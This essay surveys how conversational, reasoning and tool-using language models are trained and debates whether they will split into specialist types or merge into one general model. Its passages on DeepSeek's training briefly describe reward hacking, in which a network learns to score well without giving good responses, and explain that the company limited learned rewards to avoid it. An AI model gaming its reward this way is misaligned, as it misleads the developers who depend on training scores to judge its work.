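# Whether AI models will divide into conversational, tool-using and reasoning types, and how such types would work together

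## The three kinds of model and how each is trained

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and so do systems that solve mathematics problems, write software or search the web. Developers train leading models for three main jobs: talking with people, reasoning at length about hard problems, and acting through software tools. Researchers disagree about whether each job will have its own type of model or one model will do all three, and about how separate models would work together. Much of the disagreement is about training, because the three kinds usually begin as the same sort of network.

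### Weights, base models and post-training

A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns the text it receives into a probability for each possible next token. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that the first instruction-following assistants were built from, has 175 billion weights. Training means adjusting the weights. Once a developer releases a model, its weights normally stay fixed, whatever the user types.

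In the first and largest stage of training, the developer runs the network over web pages, books and code and adjusts the weights so that it predicts the next token better. This stage produces the base model. Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, processed about six trillion tokens at this stage, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the process as compression. Facts, grammar and common procedures are spread across the weights, where the model can use them quickly, but the record is lossy, stops at the end of training and is hard to correct precisely.

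A base model continues text, which is different from answering a request. If someone types "Plan a four-day trip from London to Lisbon for two people, for no more than £900 in all", a base model might well continue with another traveller's question, because on many web pages one such post follows another. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) starts from the mismatch between two objectives, predicting the next token on a web page and following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

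Post-training is all the training that follows the base model, and it relies on two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects examples of good responses and trains the network to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the network produces its own responses instead of copying examples. A person or program gives each response a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. All three kinds of model are trained with both methods, and their training differs mainly in where the reward comes from.

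### Conversation: rewards from human preference

The reward for a conversational model is a prediction of what people will like. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on a set of about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the fine-tuned model answered 31,000 further prompts without human labels. The reward model scored these answers, and the team used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to score higher.

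Labellers preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time at equal size. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. This is a striking result for post-training, but the evaluation used the same measure as the training, the approval of hired labellers.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT, launched on 30 November 2022, by the same procedure but with dialogues instead of single instructions. Trainers wrote conversations, playing both user and assistant, and ranked alternative versions of messages from real chats with the model. OpenAI (2022) wrote in its launch post that the resulting model was wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and that it usually guessed what an ambiguous request meant instead of asking. OpenAI also noted that this kind of reinforcement learning had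 "no source of truth". A confident mistake can receive as high a reward as a correct answer if the person comparing them does not notice the error.

A model with only this training would reply to the Lisbon request within seconds. It would offer a friendly day-by-day itinerary with approximate prices and, very likely, a total just under £900. The prices would come from the model's weights, so they could be years old, and nothing in the training would have checked that they add up to the total.

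### Reasoning: rewards from checkable answers

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained to write out its reasoning in a long "chain of thought" before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, the company's conversational model at the time, on the AIME, a demanding American high-school mathematics exam. GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average, and o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think when answering.

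OpenAI gave few details of the method, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by setting a base model problems in mathematics, coding and logic, with no supervised fine-tuning beforehand. The reward gave equal weight to getting the answer right and to putting the working and the answer in their designated places. A program could check the answer by comparing a number with the known answer or running code against test cases. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models here because of reward hacking, in which a network learns to produce responses that score well without being good.

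The arithmetic of the method is simple. For each question the model makes 16 attempts. Each attempt receives an "advantage", which measures how much better it did than its siblings:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If only the accuracy reward counts and 4 of the 16 attempts are right, those 4 score 1 and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm makes the text of the correct attempts more probable and the text of the others less probable. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing from them, so the choice of problems matters. Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University report in *GLM-4.5* (2025) that they kept their model improving by switching, later in training,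 to problems it had failed in all eight tries but could solve at least once in 512.

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Although nobody had shown it how to reason, its reasoning grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and it began to check steps and try alternative approaches. At one point, its use of the word "wait" increased suddenly. It came to deliberate at length by default because doing so led to more correct answers.

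R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese within one piece of working, was hard to read, and did poorly at writing and general questions. So DeepSeek trained the released model, R1, in stages. It began with a few thousand conversational examples, then used reinforcement learning on reasoning, then fine-tuned the model on a mixture of data. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to include R1, puts that mixture at about 800,000 samples, some of them unrelated to reasoning. A final round of reinforcement learning added human-style preferences through a reward model built from 66,000 comparisons. DeepSeek used that preference reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it found that using it for longer could lead to reward hacking. R1 was therefore trained for conversation as well as reasoning, and calling it a reasoning model describes the emphasis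 of its training.

DeepSeek also trained several smaller models on the outputs of the larger one, a technique called distillation. A smaller model learns to reproduce the larger model's worked solutions and gains much of its ability without the compute-intensive trial and error. Distillation can transfer skills between models of any type, so a model can gain another type's skills more easily than the separate training routes might suggest.

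For the Lisbon trip, a reasoning model would first list the costs: two return fares, three nights' accommodation, food and local transport. It might reach £960, replace the hotel with a cheaper one and recalculate the total before answering. The user would wait longer but get a plan whose figures add up. Without tools, however, the model would still be using prices from its training data, because it can't work out today's air fares by reasoning.

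### Action: rewards from completed tasks

A tool-using model can look the price up. To call a tool, the model writes a short piece of text in a fixed format that names a function and its inputs. Ordinary software then runs the function and adds the result to the text the model is reading. In an example from *GLM-4.5*, a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Beijing and Shanghai. The model calls a weather function once for each city and receives two forecasts, which it can use to write a reply.

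Tool-using models learn from records of whole tasks, whereas conversational models learn from pairs of instructions and responses, and reasoning models learn from worked solutions or problems with known answers. Zhang and colleagues identify the basic unit of training data for tool use as the trajectory, a sequence of states, actions and observations that runs from the request to the finished task. The web contains plenty of conversations and solved problems but very few complete records of someone clicking through a task, including mistakes and recoveries, so developers create their own. The GLM-4.5 team collected real tools and simulated others, then used language models to invent tasks for these tools and attempt them, sometimes with another model playing the user. The team kept only the attempts that judge models considered successful. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also describes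 discarding any trajectory that fails verification.

Outsiders know less about how tool-using models are trained than about the other two kinds. According to *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), synthetic data is central to tool-use training in leading open models, including Qwen3, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2, but their developers have not released the data or explained in detail how they made it.

*GLM-4.5* gives more detail about rewards and describes two schemes. The first scores each step: the model gets 1 if its call matches a reference call exactly, in name and in every field, and 0 otherwise. This teaches correct form but ties the model to a path someone chose in advance. The second lets the model run the whole task and gives 1 only if every call was well formed and the task was complete at the end. The developers check the final answer for web searches and run tests for software repairs.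 A malformed call in these tasks ends the attempt with a reward of 0. A model trained this way has to find its own route and recover from its errors. It can improve its results by taking more steps in the environment, whereas a reasoning model improves by writing more tokens.

OpenAI previewed Operator, an agent for everyday tasks such as helping to plan holidays, in January 2025 and released deep research on 2 February, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Unveils AI Research Tool After DeepSeek Disruption*. Deep research shows how closely tool use and reasoning are related. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes the model as an early version of o3, a successor to o1, optimised for browsing. It learned to search, click, scroll and run Python code through reinforcement learning, with another model grading its work against known answers or a marking scheme.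 OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* adds that the same methods were used to train o1.

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of reasoning in AI agents, express the relation in a formula. Write *h* for everything the model has seen so far, *z* for its next stretch of thinking and *a* for its next action. Then

π(*z*, *a* | *h*) = π_reason(*z* | *h*) × π_exec(*a* | *h*, *z*)

The probability of a given thought and action is the probability of the thought given the history, times the probability of the action given the history and the thought. A reasoning model without tools produces one thought and then one action, which is its answer. A tool-using model repeats this step, and the result of each action is added to the history before the next thought.

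To plan the Lisbon trip, such a model would search for fares, compare rooms, total the costs in code and return a plan with links. If the cheapest flight had sold out, it might shift the dates by a day. The whole task would take minutes. With permission to pay, the model could also make the bookings, but then an error would cost money.

### Four degrees of separation

By March 2025 journalists were writing about the differences. Axios' *AI's "freaks and geeks" divide* contrasted reasoning models such as Alibaba's QwQ-32B, strong in mathematics and code, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, whose admirers praised its taste in prose. In OpenAI's earlier tests of o1, human trainers who compared anonymous answers strongly preferred the early version of o1 to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* mentions personal writing as one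 where GPT-4o won. In April, however, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models trained to decide when and how to use tools, and announced that it was bringing its reasoning, conversational and tool-using lines together (OpenAI, 2025).

Whether the field was dividing or converging depends on what counts as a separate model, and there are at least four degrees of separation.

Models differ most deeply when they have different base models. QwQ-32B and GPT-4.5, for example, were trained separately by different companies, so they share no weights and may differ in what they know as well as in how they behave. Creating a new type this way requires a developer to repeat the most expensive stage of training.

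Developers can also make different types of model by giving one base model different post-training. Olmo 3 is the clearest public case, because its developers released the data and intermediate versions along with the finished models (*Olmo 3*, 2025). They made Think, for reasoning, and Instruct, for conversation, from the same base. Instruct's preference training used about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers with the thinking mode turned off, and included conversations of several turns. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses this family, among others, to track how each stage of post-training changes a model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that Think and Instruct still go through the same fine-tuning on reasoning examples, because it improved Instruct's mathematics and code without making its answers longer.

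A single model can also have several modes. The makers of GLM-4.5 first trained three experts, for reasoning, tool use and general chat. They then distilled millions of the experts' outputs into one model, balancing examples with and without written-out thinking so that the model could either reason first or answer immediately. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) explains how the switch works in a related model that also handles images. The developers added a marker to some prompts and trained the model to leave its thinking blank whenever the marker appeared. *GLM-5* (2026) describes their later model, whose training ends with another round of distillation to limit the loss of abilities from earlier stages.

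The shallowest separation changes only a model's instructions and tools and leaves its weights alone. Liu and colleagues distinguish methods that keep the weights frozen from those that alter them through post-training. The same model can serve as planner in one conversation and critic in another because its instructions differ. In deep research, for example, a copy of OpenAI's o3-mini with a custom prompt summarises the main model's chain of thought. The summariser is a different model from the main one, but it is a summariser because of its prompt, and a developer could give it another job by rewriting a few paragraphs.

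People who argue about "separate types" often have different degrees of separation in mind. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy predicts "speciation", a division of models into specialised kinds. GLM-4.5 could be cited for or against his prediction, because its developers trained three specialists but released one model. Olmo 3 could be counted as one model or two, because it has one base but two downloads. Users cannot tell from the outside how separate the types are, since a "think" button may switch the mode of one model or send the request to another. The degree of separation also limits what an experiment can establish. If two copies of a model cooperate well under different instructions, the result might not hold for two models built on different bases, because the copies have identical knowledge and largely identical blind spots.

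## The view that AI models will divide into distinct types

### Karpathy's speciation argument

Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, predicted in a podcast interview on 20 March 2026 that AI models would speciate, or divide into distinct types (No Priors, *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, AutoResearch, and the Loopy Era of AI*, 2026). He was then working as an independent researcher (Ma, *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*, 2026).

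The subject came up because Karpathy had been complaining about uneven abilities. He said an AI agent could seem like a brilliant programmer and a ten-year-old at the same time. It would work on code for hours without help, but when asked for a joke, it still told the one about not trusting atoms because they make everything up, which models had been telling for three or four years. He blamed training, because laboratories can apply reinforcement learning wherever a program can check the result, and jokes have no such check. The host, Sarah Guo, asked whether it made sense to keep such uneven skills in one model.

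In a transcript of the No Priors episode, Karpathy replied that the laboratories are pursuing a "monoculture", a single model meant to be intelligent in every domain. He expected more variety, as there is among animal brains, which differ because animals live in different niches. Some species, for example, have an overdeveloped visual cortex. He argued that a model with a known job similarly does not need to know everything. A much smaller model could keep a "cognitive core" and specialise in the tasks its users care about, answering faster or serving more requests. His example was a model for mathematicians who work in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

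The case for specialised models depends a lot on whether developers can isolate a "cognitive core". Karpathy said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025, in a passage that Global Advisors' *Quote* reproduces, that developers should find ways to remove some of a model's knowledge and keep its strategies for solving problems. According to the blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, he thinks models rely too much on what they have memorised, and that this is partly why agents struggle with tasks unlike anything on the internet. If developers could separate the core from the knowledge, specialists would be cheap to build, since each would need only the core and one subject. But Karpathy described this separation as work still to be done, and it looks difficult because facts and procedures share the same weights.

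He also admitted that he had seen little speciation so far. One reason he gave is that a laboratory serving the public doesn't know what people will ask, so its model has to cover everything. He thought division more likely in businesses with a specific problem, or in niches valuable enough to justify the effort. Another reason is that developers can customise a model cheaply by changing the text it reads, whereas changing its weights may damage abilities it already has, and the science of doing this safely is immature. Specialisation also has to be cheap enough to be worthwhile. In the same exchange, the speakers discussed how a laboratory that makes a good coding model comes under pressure to fold the improvement back into its main model, which works against specialisation.

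Better techniques could remove the technical obstacle, but they wouldn't make the public's questions more predictable. Karpathy's account therefore fits a future in which companies with a fixed workload use specialists and the public keeps using general models. His account is hard to test, because he gave no date and expected only "a few examples" of unbundling. He was also working outside the leading laboratories at the time, and he said in the same interview that people who do so gradually lose touch with what is coming. He joined Anthropic's pretraining team that May, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026).

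Part of the technical obstacle is already smaller than his remarks suggest. *When Smaller Models Win* (Rosenblat, 2026, republished by O'Reilly) describes LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Training can run on a consumer graphics card, the model is less likely to forget what it knew, and a hosting company can serve many such add-ons from one shared base. Because each specialist made this way is a small addition to a general model, even thousands of them would not increase the number of base models. The article also notes that many of the companies that make the leading models have stopped offering fine-tuning. Customers can still buy it elsewhere, but those companies would probably have kept offering it if they saw speciation as their future.

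### The argument from limited resources

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues for specialists on broader grounds. Its four authors, who include the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, begin by arguing that people think of themselves as general because they cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, but the best chess programs are far stronger, so the authors consider him good at chess only by human standards.

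The case for specialised AI starts from the fact that any system has finite energy, memory and time. If a system divides a budget *E* equally among *n* tasks, each gets *E*/*n*, which approaches zero as *n* grows. A system that spends the same budget on a few tasks should do those tasks better.

Tasks can also interfere with one another. In ecology, a trait that helps an organism in one niche often harms it in another, so selection tends to favour organisms suited to local conditions. Goldfeder and colleagues see the same thing in machine learning as "negative transfer", where tasks compete for space in the network or push its weights in opposite directions. Markets add selection pressure, because customers replace a model that is too expensive, unreliable or inaccurate in their domain with one that suits it better. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that separate AIs should handle tasks as different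 as folding proteins and folding laundry. Their main example of success is AlphaFold, which greatly improved the prediction of protein structures because its developers designed and trained it for that one problem.

The budget argument is sound for an unlimited number of unrelated tasks, but talking, reasoning and acting are only three jobs, and they have much in common. Dividing by *n* assumes that effort spent on one task does nothing for the others, yet the paper accepts that training on several tasks can help when they share structure. Planning a trip and explaining the plan involve the same language, the same facts and most of the same work, while protein folding and laundry share very little. Whether the three jobs help or hinder one another has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from scarcity alone. Competition also doesn't always reward specialization, since a customer who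 wants a hundred small things done may prefer one adequate product to a hundred excellent ones.

The paper also says that a combined system will fall short of the protein specialist unless it specialises internally, for example by sending each input to a different subset of its weights. Many large models already work this way, in a design known as mixture of experts. With this exception, a single model that does everything could still confirm the thesis, provided different parts of it did different work. That is a reasonable claim about how networks use their capacity, but it no longer predicts that models will divide into separate types.

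The goal they propose in place of artificial general intelligence supports the same conclusion. A system with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence could *learn* to exceed people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. The measure of success is how quickly it learns a new skill. Such a system might produce many specialists, but a system that learned so quickly would itself be rather general.

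### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues also call on mathematics. David Wolpert and William Macready published the No Free Lunch theorem for optimisation in 1997. It concerns methods of searching for good solutions. Let *X* be a finite set of candidate solutions and *Y* a finite set of possible scores. A problem is a function *f* that gives every candidate a score. A search algorithm *a* tries *m* different candidates, choosing each in the light of the scores so far, and so obtains a sequence of scores *d*. For any two algorithms *a*₁ and *a*₂, any *m* and any sequence *d*,

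Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂)

where each sum runs over every possible function from *X* to *Y*. Averaged over all problems with equal weight, every algorithm performs exactly as well as every other, including one that guesses at random. Wolpert had proved a similar result in 1996 for learning from examples.

For example, three boxes might stand in a row, each either empty or holding a prize, which makes eight possible arrangements. One searcher opens the left box and then the middle one, while another opens the right box and then the middle one. Each finds at least one prize in six of the eight arrangements. No other rule for choosing two boxes can do better, because seeing what is in one box doesn't help predict what is in the others.

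If the left box always holds a prize, four arrangements remain. The searcher who starts on the left succeeds in all four, and the other succeeds in three. They no longer tie because the problems now have a regularity that one searcher can exploit by starting on the left.

The problems people bring to a computer are like the second case. Words follow grammar, objects fall, and hotel bills add up. Almost all of the functions in the theorem's average have no such pattern, and nobody needs them solved. Later work found the exact condition for a guaranteed tie on a smaller set of problems, which is that shuffling the scores among the candidates must always give another problem in the set. Real problems don't meet this condition, because shuffling destroys their patterns. A method can therefore beat its rivals on all the problems people have and do worse only on ones that never come up in practice.

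Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem in two places. The first is against definitions of general intelligence that cover anything computable, where it has some force because the range of problems is enormous. But one of their targets, the definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, gives simpler environments more weight, so an equal-weight average doesn't apply to it. The theorem doesn't support their second use, the prediction that a system handling both proteins and laundry will lose to specialists, because it doesn't address the size of a model or how many tasks fit inside it. It also applies to specialists, so AlphaFold does no better than random guessing when averaged over all problems. A single algorithm that checks whether it has received a protein or a shirt, then runs the appropriate method, equals both specialists at their own tasks. It may be larger and need more computation,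 but then the argument depends on resources again.

Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected to an earlier version of the claim about people in December 2025. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, they argued that it rests on confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain can't be good at everything at once, but it is general in the way a Turing machine is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these, and that under real limits a brain can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions.

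The reply is correct about brains, but it shows only that people are narrow compared with the set of all functions. The theorem is irrelevant to most practical questions because it covers that same set. Hassabis can accept the reply and still say that a single brain learns to talk, reason and use tools, which is the kind of generality that matters for a forecast about three types of model.

### Small models inside agents

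Engineers who want to make agents cheaper offer a more practical case. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) is a position paper by Peter Belcak and seven co-authors, mostly at the chip company NVIDIA. They define a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds quickly enough to serve one person's agent. In 2025, most models with fewer than 10 billion weights met this definition.

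Belcak and colleagues' central observation is that the software around an agent calls a language model many times during a task, and most of those calls are narrow and repetitive, such as picking a tool, extracting a date or filling in a form. A developer pays for a large general model and then writes long prompts to confine it to a small part of its abilities. The calls also require output in one strict format, which a small model can learn through fine-tuning. Belcak and colleagues estimate that a model with 7 billion weights is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, repeats another of their estimates, that small models could take over 40% to 70% of the large-model calls in three open agent frameworks.

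They describe how a company would make the change. It records its agent's calls to the model, except those in which the model talks to a person, and removes private data from the records. It then groups similar calls into tasks, picks a small model for each task and fine-tunes it on the records. Usually 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough. The agent keeps producing new training data, so the company can repeat the process.

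One objection to the paper's view is that larger models of the same generation understand language better and so should win even at narrow tasks. The authors answer that a small model can be fine-tuned for its task, can reason for longer because it costs less to run, and receives only simple subtasks because the agent has already broken up the problem. The comparison is a little uneven, since a developer could fine-tune a large model as well, but the claim that a small model can be good enough for much less money still stands. Another objection is that big data centres serving one general model enjoy economies of scale, and the authors concede that this question is unsettled.

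In a talk recorded in Arize's *NVIDIA’s Peter Belcak Distills Why Small Language Models are the Future*, Belcak called the paper a position piece that gathers existing observations without a new benchmark or method. NVIDIA, which sells software for building such systems, later clarified that it expects them to mix small and large models, with large models kept for work that needs their breadth. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, largely agrees and reserves large models for hard reasoning, delicate safety judgements and long documents.

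The authors promised to publish replies, and NVIDIA's page for them has one, a July 2025 letter from Alexei Novikov. He pointed out that some people see reasoning models as an alternative to agent workflows. Belcak agreed that some do, and answered that small models can reason too. That does not fully address Novikov's point, because the case for small models assumes that software has already divided the task into easy pieces. If one reasoning model plans and carries out the whole task itself, there may be far fewer pieces to give to small models.

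Better evidence comes from *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, October 2026), which tested the proposal on Wactorz, an open-source home-automation system, using data from a real household and a real office. Wactorz calls a language model to classify what the user wants, label the type of device request, turn it into commands, plan longer automations and write code for them. The team ran nine models on 280 cases. The best all-round local model, Gemma4 26B, was statistically indistinguishable from two hosted Claude models on every task except code, where it got 80% correct against their 94% and 100%. The result for device commands was borderline, because the larger Claude model was right on all five cases that separated it from Gemma. In tests of the live system, using the hosted model only for planning and code worked as well as using it for everything,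 at 28% of the cost.

That saves money, but it is weaker support for distinct types. The models were general-purpose, and the team did not train them for the calls it assigned them. Picking the best local model for each purpose gave 91.8% accuracy overall, about one point more than the 90.7% from using Gemma4 26B throughout. Using the larger Claude model for everything was the most accurate arrangement on the benchmark, at 95.4%.

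Models trained for one narrow job are stronger evidence for this view. *Exstill* cites a model with 8 billion weights, trained to choose among more than ten thousand tools, that beat one with 402 billion on ToolBench, a test of tool use. Rosenblat lists a 4-billion-weight search model that outscored Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some benchmarks, and another that runs commands for a larger model with no loss of ability. The larger models in such comparisons are soon outdated, but the results show that training for one job can make up for a large difference in size.

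A small model's advantage on each call can disappear over a whole task, however. Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, compare a small model that gets 95% of steps right with a large one that gets 99% right and uses ten times as much energy per call. A task of 20 steps succeeds only if every step does, so the small model completes 0.95²⁰, or about 36% of its attempts, and the large one about 82%. If failed attempts run to the end and start again, the energy used per completed task stands in the ratio

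small ÷ large = 0.1 × (0.99 ÷ 0.95)ⁿ

for a task of *n* steps. At 20 steps the small model still uses less than a quarter of the energy. The two draw level at about 56 steps, and beyond that the large model is cheaper to run. In a pilot with 15 open models on two artificial tasks, the predicted crossover fell within the observed range in 72 of 88 cases. At 100 steps, a model with 1.7 billion weights used almost four times as much energy per completed task as one with 8 billion.

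*Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) reports that, in one comparison over 40 tasks, switching the agent from a small model to a large one raised its success rate by 26.7 percentage points, at a higher cost per task. As agents take on longer work, the case for small models will depend on specialists that are more reliable at each step as well as cheaper.

### Division by subject and division by job

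People who predict specialised models often combine two forecasts, that there will be separate models for subjects such as mathematics, law or biology, and that there will be separate models for jobs such as talking, acting and reasoning. Karpathy's Lean model and AlphaFold are subject specialists. Belcak and colleagues divide models by job, and imagine an agent with one small model for conversation and another for set tasks assigned by its software.

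Dividing models by subject is different from dividing them by job. A useful Lean model has to reason at length, run the proof checker and explain its progress to a mathematician, so it does all three jobs within one subject. A reasoning model such as DeepSeek's R1 focuses mostly on reasoning but covers many subjects. Models could therefore divide into legal, medical and mathematical types without dividing into conversational, tool-using and reasoning types.

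The arguments also divide between specialising by subject and specialising by job. Karpathy's idea of a cognitive core favours subjects, because a specialist model sheds knowledge it doesn't need but keeps the general ability to solve problems. Division by job would move that ability to a separate reasoning model. His complaint about jokes is closer to an argument about jobs, since training with checkable rewards improves conversation less than other skills. He returned to the point in October 2026, adding that companies concentrate on the skills that earn the most, according to 华尔街见闻's *刚刚，Karpathy警告：全人类对AI的认知正在彻底撕裂*. But progress can also be uneven within a single model, which is what he was describing in March.

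Negative transfer is the part of Goldfeder and colleagues' argument that could support a division by job, because a reward for pleasing people and a reward for correct answers may change the same weights in conflicting ways. But their examples are about subjects, not jobs. The small-model studies do concern jobs, but mostly ones much narrower than acting or reasoning, such as choosing a tool or switching off a lamp. They also provide little evidence about conversation. Belcak and colleagues exclude user-facing calls from their conversion procedure, and Kasnesis and colleagues did not test the part of Wactorz that handles ordinary chat.

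## The view that one general model will do all three jobs

### How the companies argue for it

In early 2025, when OpenAI was offering GPT-4o and its reasoning models separately, Anthropic argued for combining them. Its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, could answer almost at once or think at length first. In *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025), Anthropic noted that people use "a single brain for both quick responses and deep reflection", and concluded that reasoning should be part of leading models instead of a separate model. Users could turn extended thinking on or off, and developers could limit it to any number of tokens up to 128,000. The price per token was the same in both modes. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) explains that both modes used the same model, with the same weights.

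The comparison with the brain is weak evidence for a single model, since brains have specialised regions and Karpathy used animal brains to argue for specialised models. Anthropic's other argument, that one model is easier to use, is stronger. Someone who asks about a trip to Lisbon can't know beforehand whether the request needs a second's thought or several minutes of searching. A single model can start on the request and determine how much work it needs.

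Google took the same position a month later. Kavukcuoglu (2025), then chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, announced in *Gemini 2.5* that Google would build thinking into all its models, partly so that they could support more capable agents. Gemini 3 introduced named levels of thinking, which Google treats as relative guidelines rather than fixed numbers of tokens. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* recommends a high level for work such as scanning code for vulnerabilities, and a low one for writing summaries or extracting data.

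By default, a Gemini model thinks more about harder requests. Google's guide for developers lists four thinking levels, from minimal to high, but the stronger models are losing the option to think very little. Developers can't turn thinking off in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.5 and 3.6 Flash accept the minimal level, but 3.7 and 3.8 Flash return an error. The cheaper Flash-Lite models still use the minimal level by default. Google's models differ mainly in size and price, and all of them can think.

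With "adaptive thinking", Anthropic's models decide for each request whether to think and for how long, a choice that users used to make. The model can also think again between tool calls. The developer sets only a general level of effort. At low effort the model skips thinking on simple tasks, and at high effort, the default, it almost always thinks. Adaptive thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2. In Anthropic's programming tool, a higher effort setting also makes Claude read more files, check more of its work and get further through a task before consulting the user, according to the company's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*. Anthropic thus treats reasoning and action as parts of the total work that goes into a request.

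OpenAI's position is less consistent. Its Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI removed from it what the company's *Model Release Notes* call "outdated guidance for pre-reasoning models". OpenAI evidently no longer expects to write rules for models that can't reason. But this is one clause in a list of edits, and the Model Spec covers behaviour, so it doesn't show how many models the company will build.

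The rest of the release notes show reasoning and tool use merging while conversation stays partly separate. In September 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex for programming and advised customers to use GPT-5 for everything else. Five months later it combined the training of the two lines in GPT-5.3-Codex, and in March 2026 it released GPT-5.4, which it called "a single frontier model" for reasoning, coding and agentic work. Throughout this time OpenAI kept a separate series of Instant models for quick replies, and in May 2026 it updated GPT-5.5 Instant to sound more natural in everyday conversation.

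### The argument that skills transfer

Supporters of this view argue that the three skills depend on one another. An agent needs reasoning to act well, because it has to choose its next step, notice when a step has failed and change its plan. To talk well about anything practical, a model needs both tools and reasoning, because a friendly answer about a trip to Lisbon is no use if the fares are out of date or the total is wrong.

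As part of its evidence on action, Anthropic had several Claude models play the video game Pokémon Red, giving them a simple memory, the pixels of the screen and functions for pressing buttons. Claude 3.0 Sonnet never got out of the house where the game begins. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first in the series with extended thinking, beat three of the game's bosses. On OSWorld, a test of using a computer by mouse and keyboard, it started slightly ahead of its predecessor, and its lead grew as the two took more steps. Anthropic credits the combination of extended thinking and agent training. Since the new model had more of both, the comparison can't show how much either contributed, or whether practice at reasoning improved the model's actions.

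*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's later general model, describes one way reasoning supports action. The previous version, V3.2, kept its reasoning while it was calling tools but discarded it whenever the user sent a new message, so in a long task it had to work out the state of the problem again. V4 keeps all its earlier reasoning when it is using tools, but still discards it in ordinary conversation, where DeepSeek found that keeping it brought little benefit. A separate tool-using model that received only a reasoning model's conclusions would have a similar difficulty to V3.2's after every handoff. Reasoning and action seem to depend on each other more closely than either does on conversation.

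The evidence that reasoning improves conversation is mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro led LMArena, a ranking based on which answers people prefer, as well as tests of mathematics and science. A model that reasons can therefore please people too, but Kavukcuoglu attributed the results to a better base model and better post-training, and did not isolate the effect of reasoning. In 2025 OpenAI began using its reasoning models for ChatGPT conversations in which users showed acute distress. By October it had trained GPT-5 Instant to handle these conversations just as well, according to the company, and used that model instead because it replied faster. Reasoning seems to have helped with these conversations, but a faster model could be trained to handle them without it.

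Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 to have a certain character in its replies, but did not apply this training to its extended thinking, because it wanted the model to be free to try whatever thoughts led to the answer. It warned that the thinking could therefore seem more detached and impersonal than the replies. One model can evidently write in two different styles, which weakens the objection that long deliberation must make a model worse at conversation, although early o1 did lose to GPT-4o at personal writing.

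*DeepSeek-V4* makes a different claim about transfer, that the model's reasoning made it a more robust judge of answers that a program can't check. During training, the model scored these answers itself against a written marking scheme, without a separate reward model, and DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to improve its scoring at the same time. The paper reports that the model needed only a small, varied set of human annotations. If reasoning did help, an ability learned on checkable problems improves the training signal for work that a program can't check, which includes much of conversation.

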